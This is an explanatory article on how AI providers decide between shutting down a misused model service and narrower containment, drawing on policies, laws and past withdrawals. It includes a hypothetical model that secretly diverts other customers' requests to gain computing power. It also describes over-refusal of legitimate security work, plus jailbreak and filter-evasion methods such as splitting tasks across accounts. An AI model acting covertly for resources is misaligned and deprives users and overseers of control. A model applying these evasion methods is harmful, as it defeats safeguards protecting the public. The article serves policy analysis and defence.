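# When misuse should shut down a deployed AI service, and when narrower containment is enough

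## What shutting down and containing an AI service mean

When a company learns that somebody is misusing its artificial intelligence (AI) service, it has to decide how much of the service to switch off. The service is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks for its users. People reach it over the internet, in a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Every request passes through computers that the provider controls, so the provider can block some requests, users or countries and keep serving the rest. Containment is any such measure that limits misuse while the service keeps running. Full shutdown ends all access to a model or service until the provider restores or retires it.

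### Misuse and the filters against it

A person misuses an AI service when they use it to cause harm or to break the provider's rules, for example by having a chatbot write an email in a bank's name to trick the bank's customers out of their passwords. Harm that a system causes unprompted is not misuse.

Providers train their models to refuse such requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's lock, the user might ask for a scene in a novel where an old burglar teaches an apprentice. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of request and narrow if it works on only a few.

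Because training alone does not prevent jailbreaks, many providers add a classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. For example, it can block the request for the fake bank message before the main model answers. In a report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes several ways to build a classifier. The simplest is to prompt a second language model to check whether a text contains harmful content. A developer can also train a model specifically for this task, or use a probe, a small detector that needs little computing power and examines the main model's internal activity instead of its words.

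A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Helton (2026) describes an ordinary example in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, about new settings for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at set points while a programmer records changes to a project. Helton received a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. A provider can reduce such errors by loosening the classifier, but then a larger number of dangerous requests get through. The Forum treats this trade-off as inherent to detection, though better classifiers can reduce it.

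### The range of responses

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give the fullest early list of responses in *Deployment Corrections*, a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They sort the options into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and permitted uses, with shutdown as the most extreme option, and they expect developers to combine them. The table lists eight common measures from narrowest to widest, though the order is approximate because a strict classifier can inconvenience more people than the loss of a minor feature.

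| Response | What it stops | Who else feels it | How fast the provider can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | One known abuser, until that person opens another account | Anyone who shares the account | On appeal or after a fixed period; some blocks have no undo |
| Limiting request rates | Misuse that depends on volume | Heavy but honest users | Almost at once, by changing a setting |
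| Adding or tightening a classifier | Recognisable kinds of dangerous request | People whose honest work resembles an attack | Quickly for a changed cut-off, more slowly if the classifier needs retraining |
| Removing a feature | Misuse that needs the feature, such as web browsing | Everyone who relied on it | Quickly, though customers may have to repair their products |
| Requiring verified identity | Anonymous abuse and repeated sign-ups | Users who cannot or will not prove who they are | At once for the rule; days or weeks for a user awaiting approval |
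| Blocking a country | Access from that territory | All law-abiding users there | Quickly, by changing a list |
| Reverting to an older model | Misuse that needs the newer model's abilities | All users of the newer model | Once the developer has repaired the newer model |
| Full shutdown | All misuse through the service | Every user, and the customers of every product built on it | After repair and testing; never, if the developer destroys the model |

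Banning accounts is the routine way to contain misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but so few banned users appealed that the figures cannot show how many bans were mistaken. The figures also don't measure dangerous misuse, because Anthropic also bans people for signing up from an unsupported location and for other breaches of its terms.

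Banning an account affects more people when many users share it. A business that builds on OpenAI's models sends all its customers' requests through a single organization account. OpenAI's guide for developers asks such businesses to attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request. If OpenAI suspects misuse, it may first delay the answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. An organization that keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning email, usually for seven days, loses access to the model. The rules for suspected cyberattack work are somewhat more lenient. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company withdraws access temporarily, from one user if the business supplies identifiers and possibly from the entire organization if it does not, and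 a customer can appeal before the seven-day period ends.

Rate limits restrict how much someone can misuse a service, but not what they can use it for. Providers already set them for billing and to allocate capacity. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that four large vendors document, gives Anthropic's limits as 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier of API customers and up to 4,000 for a higher one. Tightening such a limit can slow a disinformation campaign, but it does very little against a person who needs one correct answer about a pathogen. For that threat, O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering outputs.

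The Forum notes that a user can get around filters by splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Filters also burden honest users, especially security specialists, whose requests look like those of attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how investigators at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use commercial models to analyse an intrusion into their own systems. The models refused requests containing real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. A classifier can also react to text that the user never wrote, because Anthropic checks files and web search results as well as the user's message.

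A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can send a refused request to another Claude model, which can usually still answer it. A service can therefore revert to a less capable model for individual requests while everyone else stays on the newer one. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers a milder case, in which the answer is only delayed, and tells users that the notice of a check does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

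Identity checks let a provider relax its filters for some people while keeping them strict for the public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access for security work. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their registration details and, for the higher tiers, evidence about their testing teams. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand is delaying middle-tier decisions. It sets no target for the highest tier. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations. Approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

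Removing a feature, blocking a country and reverting everyone to an older model all affect people whether or not they misused the service. Each measure works only if the misuse depends on what the provider takes away. O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing earlier versions along with the current one when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem.

Full shutdown removes that uncertainty, at least for the service in question, but it can break customers' applications. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could lead to loss of life or serious economic damage. They therefore want developers and customers to agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an earlier model, other software or human staff. They count several acts as shutdown, from pulling a model off the market to cutting the power or destroying the model and its data, and only destruction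 is irreversible. Containment depends on telling dangerous use from other use, and they describe a hypothetical case in which a company can no longer do this. Facing a wave of jailbreaks, the company considers keeping the service open for a list of trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it closes the service to everyone.

A provider seldom knows at the outset whether it is in that position. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore stages the response. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access without waiting to learn the cause. Over the first day, they extend the block to related variants, and they fix the problem at its source over days or weeks. Microsoft wants at least one containment measure ready to run within 60 minutes. A quick, reversible measure gives the provider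 time to make the larger decision, though harm may continue in the meantime if the first block is too narrow.

### Thresholds for release, reporting and shutdown

Discussions of when to shut a service down often borrow the word "threshold" from rules that serve other purposes. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, usually before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes these thresholds as triggers for extra scrutiny, safeguards or both. Developers test whether a model has reached one, which can happen without anyone misusing the model. OpenAI, for example, classifies its GPT-6 Cyber model as "Critical" for cybersecurity and supplies it to approved customers under additional safeguards. The classification describes the model's ability and does not indicate current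 misuse.

A reporting threshold sets when a provider must tell a regulator, the police or another outside party about an incident. The Forum's report on safeguards recommends that developers set internal thresholds for escalating concerns to government agencies. When an incident crosses one, the company must report it, but the service can continue unchanged. It makes sense to set this threshold low, because an agency that hears from several companies may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

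A severity threshold is the level of actual or expected harm that triggers a stated response, which here is full shutdown. Worked examples are scarce. O'Brien and colleagues offer one for biological weapons, in which the threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or has designed a harmless organism using similar capabilities. The company then calls an emergency meeting and, despite the possibility of a pandemic, contains the model rather than shutting it down fully. It keeps the model available to a list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one provider's policy that lists full removal from the market as a last resort, and finds that the policy does not specify exactly what would trigger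 removal. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still called for standard playbooks on when to revoke access or roll back a model.

### A discovered weakness and harm that has occurred

The definition of a severity threshold covers both actual and expected harm, which call for different judgments. A researcher who reports a jailbreak has found a weakness that perhaps nobody has exploited. If a criminal uses the same jailbreak to break into a company's network, harm has occurred. O'Brien and colleagues accept either kind of harm as grounds for acting on a deployed model, including shutting it down.

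When the problem is a weakness, the provider weighs the certain disruption of interrupting the service against an estimate of what attackers might do before the weakness is repaired. The repair may come soon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. If they are right, how long the danger lasts depends a good deal on how quickly the provider learns of the jailbreak, and a temporary restriction may be enough until it is fixed. In the summer of 2026, companies began to draft scales for rating jailbreaks, which are weaknesses of this sort.

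The choice between containment and shutdown depends on the harm still to come. Harm that has already occurred gives firmer evidence and is one of the better guides to future harm, but it does not always justify a shutdown. If one person commits a grave crime by a method that nobody else knows, banning that person and repairing the classifier could prevent a repetition. A universal jailbreak that is spreading on public forums may threaten far more people, even if nobody has used it yet.

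### Who can act, and where control ends

The developer has the most complete control, since it can change the model, its classifiers and its terms of access. It often shares the power to shut the service down with a cloud host, which rents out the computers the model runs on and may also sell access to the model. Anthropic's models, for example, are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so a full shutdown has to cover all of these channels. O'Brien and colleagues think that hosts may have unique leverage over monitoring and shutdown.

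Ansari finds that major vendors already have a commercial basis for fifteen of twenty possible controls on running models, including access control, output filters, regional limits and rate limits. Their availability does not establish that they would withstand a determined opponent. The survey rates the off-switch as only partly in place. The procedures it cites cover suspending individual customers and retiring old models as planned, but none is a plan for stopping a whole platform in an emergency.

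A business customer that builds a product on the model can remove a feature or bar one of its own users. It may be the only party that knows who the user is, because OpenAI advises businesses to scramble names and email addresses before passing on an identifier. OpenAI therefore relies on these businesses to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. A government usually cannot turn off a service itself, so it works through companies, by an order or the threat of a penalty. For example, a US order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes that suspension as driven by export controls.

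All these powers depend on somebody still controlling access to the model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and some developers publish theirs as files that anyone can download. The developer can still close its own website or API, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that publication removes every restriction that depends on serving the model and leaves the developer no effective way to update the safeguards. Further training on a small set of examples can undo the refusals that the developer built in. A leak of secret weights has much the same result. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable there.

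Open models also affect how much a provider gains by shutting down a service it controls. An attacker who loses access to a hosted model can run an open one instead, as the Hugging Face investigators did, if a capable enough one exists. The closer open models come to the hosted one in the relevant skill, the less misuse a shutdown prevents, but honest users still lose the service.

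## 2016 to 2024: early withdrawals and the first response plans

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each withdrew an AI service between 2016 and 2023 without a published threshold for doing so. Misuse caused only one of these withdrawals, that of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

### Tay, Galactica and ChatGPT in Italy

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the style of a young American woman, on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was repeating users' racist remarks and then producing its own. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the way Tay responded to comments. Microsoft took the bot offline after 16 hours. It apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, promised to bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could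 better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test and had to withdraw it again, this time permanently. Banning the abusive users would have come too late, since the bot was by then writing offensive posts of its own.

Meta's Galactica was a language model for scientific work. Yann LeCun, the company's chief scientist, advertised that it could turn a short prompt into a paper with references and formulas. Users of the public demo soon found that it invented some references. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* describes citations that named real authors but linked to papers that did not exist. The demo also returned nothing for queries such as "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of automated filters. Meta took it down on 17 November 2022, about three days after announcing it. In a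 statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the company called this a pause and gave no date or condition for a return. The demo stayed closed, though researchers could still obtain the models.

Galactica was a tool for writing scientific papers, and it invented references, so it was failing at its intended task whatever its users' motives. LeCun described the episode as misuse, complaining in a passage from MIT Technology Review that Hasnain (2022) copied that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing" the demo. A year later, Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, largely conceded the tool's failure in remarks that Willison (2023) quotes. He wrote that his team of eight was overstretched and had released a demo of a base model without checks. A base model is one that has not yet been trained further to follow instructions and refuse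 harmful requests.

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency procedure to restrict OpenAI's processing of personal data from people in Italy. The authority's board ratified the order nine days later. The case involved neither misuse nor a full shutdown. Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) gives two of the grounds for the order: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. A later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), lists two others. ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

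The order restricted data processing, and OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. Users elsewhere kept their access, so this was containment by country. In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set out nine measures and agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI carried out seven of them by 30 April. The seven included a privacy notice, tools for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age gate based on the age users declared. A plan for verifying users' ages was not due until the end of May. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023).

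The Garante's investigation continued and led to a €15 million fine in November 2024. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports. The ruling did not concern the 2023 block, which had ended three years earlier.

OpenAI knew what it had to do to restore the service and by when. Microsoft had made Tay's return depend on its own confidence, a condition nobody outside the company could check, and Meta had set no condition.

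### A response plan for catastrophic risks

In *Deployment Corrections*, the September 2023 framework introduced in the previous section, O'Brien and colleagues cite Tay and Galactica as evidence that companies do shut down faulty models. They also note that both services closed before other products depended on them, and they worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers build on it.

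Their framework addresses much larger dangers than offensive tweets. They use "catastrophic risk" to mean something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and they want a plan for when testing before release misses such a danger. Some dangers appear only after release, for example when users find a way to connect a model to new tools.

#### Twenty measures in five categories

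The framework's five categories contain twenty measures. A company can limit users with a blocklist, which excludes named people or groups, or an allowlist, which admits only approved ones. It can keep an allowlist ready so that hospitals or power companies still have access when everyone else loses it. Limits on frequency can cap the number of prompts, users, applications that run on the model, or calls the model makes to other software.

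Capability restrictions change how the model works. A company can shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) or reset a conversation after a set number of exchanges. It can stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). It can also filter outputs, try to remove a dangerous skill through more training, or limit how far the model acts on its own. Use restrictions include banning high-stakes applications, offering versions that suit only one task, and removing the model's access to tools such as a web browser.

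The framework lists another form of shutdown, a moratorium, under which the company may not release the model again until an independent review approves it.

#### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues adapt their four stages from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. Most of the work falls in the first stage, preparation. The company lists the catastrophes it fears, traces each to specific weaknesses, sets triggers for a response and records who may make which decisions. O'Brien and colleagues would automate the decision where people are too slow. For example, a filter should immediately block instructions for designing a new pathogen, because the damage may be done once a user has read them. Staff also need the authority to act on dangers that nobody foresaw, even if no trigger has fired.

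A company can give that authority to many employees rather than one executive. Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker on a production line stop it, and Amazon lets customer support staff withdraw a defective product. O'Brien and colleagues offer these as models but leave each company to decide how to divide the authority. They also suggest making the plans binding, through voluntary commitments or penalties, because a company could otherwise ignore its plan when following it became expensive.

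In the second stage, monitoring and analysis, the company keeps testing the deployed model and watches its inputs and outputs, users' complaints and the news. Analysts separate real incidents from false alarms and authorised activity, such as planned security tests. They pass serious cases to the head of the security operations centre, which usually keeps watch around the clock, and then to the chief information security officer.

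Execution begins once analysts have confirmed a serious incident. The company alerts government agencies and other developers, judges the severity, limits the damage and then repairs the underlying fault. If a user is designing a pathogen with the model's help, disabling the account may be enough at first. If the user has already circulated the design, the company cannot recall it, but it can stop others from repeating the method by admitting only approved customers until it has a repair.

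During recovery, the company tests the repaired model, ideally with outside experts, and reviews why its earlier checks failed. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If no repair is good enough, the company should consider retiring the model. They also recommend writing exceptions into service contracts, because these often promise a minimum percentage of time online, which could pressure a company to restore a dangerous model early.

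#### When to shut down

O'Brien and colleagues compare emergency shutdown with the systems that stop nuclear reactors, financial trading and elevators. The comparison explains the purpose of shutdown well, which is to stop a fault before it becomes a disaster, but it helps less with deciding when to shut down. A reactor's protection system responds to sensor readings, while a developer has no comparable instrument for measuring the danger that a language model poses. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that work on where to set the threshold for shutdown was at an early stage. Their general rule is to use a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

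They recommend no numerical trigger. The only number that triggers a response is in a hypothetical case, in which a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug and the model secretly diverts other customers' requests to get more computing power. About 15% of all requests receive unrelated answers, rising to 30% within an hour or so. When customers have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, the company's API automatically closes to everyone except a small group of essential users.

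The trigger is less sensitive than it looks. People see only about a tenth of the unrelated answers, because software handles the rest. Even if they marked every one they saw, the complaint rate would be 1.5% when 15% of answers were unrelated, and it would reach 3% only when 30% were. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain why they chose 3%. Reaching 3% triggers only containment. The leader of the security team orders the full shutdown later, while the chief executive is asleep, because the cause is unknown and the problem is large. The case gives no figure for misuse, because the model diverted the requests unprompted.

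Misuse does drive another of their hypothetical cases. A company raises the hourly limit on customers' prompts, and people use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government and to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, and lifts it several months later after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards. The harm is grave, but the attackers needed to send many requests, so a rate limit could stop them. In the jailbreak wave described earlier, by contrast, no narrower measure would have kept the attackers out. Across these examples, whether to shut down the whole service depends less on the amount of harm than on whether a narrower measure would still work.

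#### Why a company might fail to act

A company may not recognise an incident in time. Patient attackers can spread their activity over months so that no single event raises an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more of these attackers but produces more false alarms, and staff who see too many begin to ignore them. If the alarm triggers an automatic shutdown, each false alarm could interrupt the service for every user. Some failures also happen too fast for people to manage. O'Brien and colleagues recall a software fault in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

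Even a company that recognises the danger has reasons to delay withdrawing a model. It may lose revenue and customers, face lawsuits over broken contracts, and watch a less cautious competitor take its place. It may also expect open models to reach the same abilities soon, which would make withdrawal pointless in the long run. O'Brien and colleagues propose refunds, clearer contracts and regulation. They also mention a mutual insurance pool, like those shipowners use, which could cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. They admit these ideas are tentative.

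The framework is limited as a guide to misuse because it relies on hypothetical cases and leaves the threshold open. O'Brien and colleagues list when automatic measures should trigger as a question for future research. Developers took up that question in their own safety policies in 2025, and in 2026 several companies turned to scales for rating jailbreaks.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made the ability to shut down a model mandatory. Both houses passed it at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

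The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensively fine-tuned versions of them. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models, copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. This is wider than ending users' access, because the developer also had to be able to stop training and its own internal use.

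Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly and write a safety protocol detailing the conditions under which it would do so. The legislature left those conditions to the developer, requiring only that it consider, when shutting down, whether the interruption could disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water supplies. The developer would have had to publish the protocol but could have blacked out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, so the public might not have learned what the conditions were. The state's attorney general could have demanded the complete text.

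The bill's best-known figure, $500 million, was part of its definition of "critical harm". The definition covered four kinds of harm that a model caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
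- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. This exclusion is an early legal version of capability gain, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model's help than with the tools already available.

Under the bill, a developer could not offer a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The $500 million figure helped define that risk, which was to be judged in advance, and the bill did not require a shutdown when damage reached that sum. Separately, the developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including unauthorized use of the model to cause it.

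The attorney general could ask a court for an order against a developer that broke these rules. A first violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model just above the $100 million line, that is about $10 million.

Newsom objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models, although smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. These objections are partly persuasive for misuse, because a criminal can do serious damage with a cheap model that is good at one task. But a rule covering every model would have placed the same duties on small developers, for whom they would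 have been a much heavier burden.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in August 2024 that a compulsory "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open models, because somebody else might turn them off. The bill the legislature passed partly addressed this worry by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But it also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer used to train or run models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. A business running an open model at that scale could therefore still have lost access if its host shut down the machines.

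California enacted a narrower law on frontier developers, SB 53, in 2025, and a state proposal of 2026 took up shutdown again.

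## 2025: what company policies and California law set as triggers

O'Brien and colleagues had left open when a company should take a deployed model out of service. By 2025, twelve AI developers had published policies on severe risks from their models, and that September California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish such a policy. Most of the conditions in these documents apply to unreleased models. xAI and Anthropic also set conditions for withdrawing deployed models, but neither tied withdrawal to a measured amount of misuse.

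### Conditions for release

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve policies element by element in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the December edition, nine of the policies had conditions for halting deployment plans, under which the company would hold a model back if dangerous capabilities emerged before it had suitable safeguards. METR had counted eight in March. The addition is xAI's policy (2025), which early that year was still a draft for models the company had not begun to develop. Withdrawing a model because people misuse it is not among the nine elements METR compares.

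The count is therefore a poor guide to how many companies would withdraw a model from service. As evidence that xAI has a halting condition, METR quotes two test results the company requires for deployment. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

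Both figures are exact, so it is easy to check whether a model meets them, but they may not measure the right thing. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from a model whose aims differ from its developer's. The biology and chemistry figure is more relevant to misuse, but it measures how a model handles questions that xAI and its partners prepared, and an attacker will write different ones.

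Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To judge whether a model had reached this threshold, the company compared what such people could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year.

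Suppose a model crosses this threshold, and its developer adds a classifier and releases the model. Six months later, a jailbreak that defeats the classifier spreads on a public forum. Many more people can now use the dangerous capability, but repeating the capability test would give the same result, because the model has not changed and the test does not measure access.

People can also do serious harm with a model that is below every threshold. A model that is useless for making weapons may still help a gang defraud thousands of pensioners, and a threshold for weapons doesn't set a limit on fraud. To decide whether to withdraw a model, the developer has to know whether its safeguards still work and how much harm is getting past them.

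### Shutdown while xAI prepares a narrower response

xAI, which develops the Grok models, reserves the right to shut a system down. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI lists four steps that it may take on learning of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event:

- It may notify law enforcement and other agencies that could help to prevent the event.
- If somebody is actively using its systems in the event, it may revoke access for the accounts involved.
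- If leaving a system running "would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event", it may temporarily shut that system down fully until it has developed a more targeted response.
- It may review the event afterwards to see what it should change.

xAI lists measures against accounts before shutdown but does not promise to try them first. Each step has its own condition and both are optional, so the company could shut Grok down without first banning anyone, or keep it running even after deciding that the condition for shutdown was met.

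O'Brien and colleagues treat shutdown as a last resort, whereas under xAI's clause it is a stopgap that gives staff time to prepare a narrower measure. This makes sense when a threat is urgent and poorly understood. If xAI learned that an unknown jailbreak was producing usable instructions for a nerve agent, it could not yet write a filter against the jailbreak, and banning the accounts it knew about would not stop other users from trying. Closing the service for a day might then be the only quick way to stop the misuse. But xAI sets no limit on how long such a closure may last, so a "temporary" shutdown could continue for as long as staff had no narrower measure ready.

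The trigger depends on xAI's judgment. The company gives no probability, and the words "materially" and "unjustifiably" leave it wide discretion. "Materially" rules out trivial increases in danger. "Unjustifiably" implies that some increases would be acceptable, presumably because of the service's benefits to other users, but xAI does not explain how it would weigh the danger against those benefits. The clause also does not identify who decides. The framework assigns "risk owners" to reduce the risks the company has identified, but does not mention whether they can order a shutdown.

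In its August framework, xAI focuses particularly on requests that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. This threshold helps the company decide which requests need the strongest safeguards. xAI does not link it to the "catastrophic event" in the shutdown clause, though a reader might reasonably assume that the event is of similar size.

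In December 2025, xAI reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* to comply with SB 53. It kept the shutdown clause but replaced its own figures with the new law's definition of catastrophic risk. It also assigned the risk owners to watch for critical incidents through internal testing, automated alerts and public comments on X.

Under the version of 30 June 2026, xAI may now shut a system down if running it would materially and unjustifiably increase "the likelihood of a risk" (xAI, 2026). Taken literally, this lets the company act on much smaller dangers than before, since almost any possible harm is a risk. The wording may only be loose, because the same document uses "risk" as a label for its four main concerns: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. Under either reading, the company is still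 not required to shut the system down.

Under the June version, xAI may also re-evaluate a deployed model after a serious incident, and it commits to continuing "the use of the model" only if it finds the risks acceptable. This version replaces the August and December figures for restricted questions and dishonest answers with tiers of risk and an overall judgment based on all the available evidence. The new approach is more flexible but harder for an outsider to check.

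### Withdrawal when safeguards are missing

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made a firmer commitment for cases where a model needed the stricter safeguards called ASL-3 and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately. The company would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. It could block some of the model's answers, switch to a less capable model for a dangerous subject, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers.

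If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The model could return once the company met the ASL-3 standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

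Anthropic thus committed to trying containment first and withdrawing the model if containment failed. It expected to need withdrawal only rarely. The rule applied when a model was too capable for its safeguards. It did not require any misuse, and even a large amount of misuse would not have triggered it by itself.

A jailbreak could perhaps have triggered withdrawal indirectly. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to show that it would find and repair jailbreaks quickly enough to stop them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. If a serious jailbreak went unrepaired for weeks, the company might have concluded that the model no longer met the standard, and the rule on withdrawal would then have applied. This is an inference from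 two parts of the policy that Anthropic did not expressly connect.

Anthropic dealt with severe jailbreaks more directly in a passage on readiness. It promised to develop and rehearse internal procedures for them, including "restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". This condition resembles the one implied by O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases. But the policy does not define a safety emergency, and restricting access could mean anything from closing some accounts to shutting down the service.

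The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July 2026, has no rule requiring the company to withdraw a deployed model. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be no safer. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company still commits to keeping protections at least as robust as ASL-3, including classifiers and rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

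Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use the report to make deployment decisions. The board and the trust must also approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

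*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives the new approach qualified support. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The collective action argument applies more strongly to developing new models than to responding to misuse of an existing one. Withdrawing Anthropic's model prevents little harm if a rival's service gives attackers the same help. But a jailbreak may work on only one company's model, and that model may be better than its rivals at the attackers' task. The company can then prevent real harm by acting alone.

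### Four developers with broader conditions

METR's December comparison includes the conditions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft set for halting deployment. All four companies base these conditions on descriptions or judgments rather than numbers.

| Developer | Condition | Kind of trigger | Effect on a model already in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It does not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | A described capability, then a judgment about safeguards | The condition takes effect before release |
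| Google DeepMind | It deploys a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal body accepts the case for its safety | A described capability, then a judgment about the remaining risk | Monitoring may lead the company to revise its safeguards, and the internal body reviews important changes |
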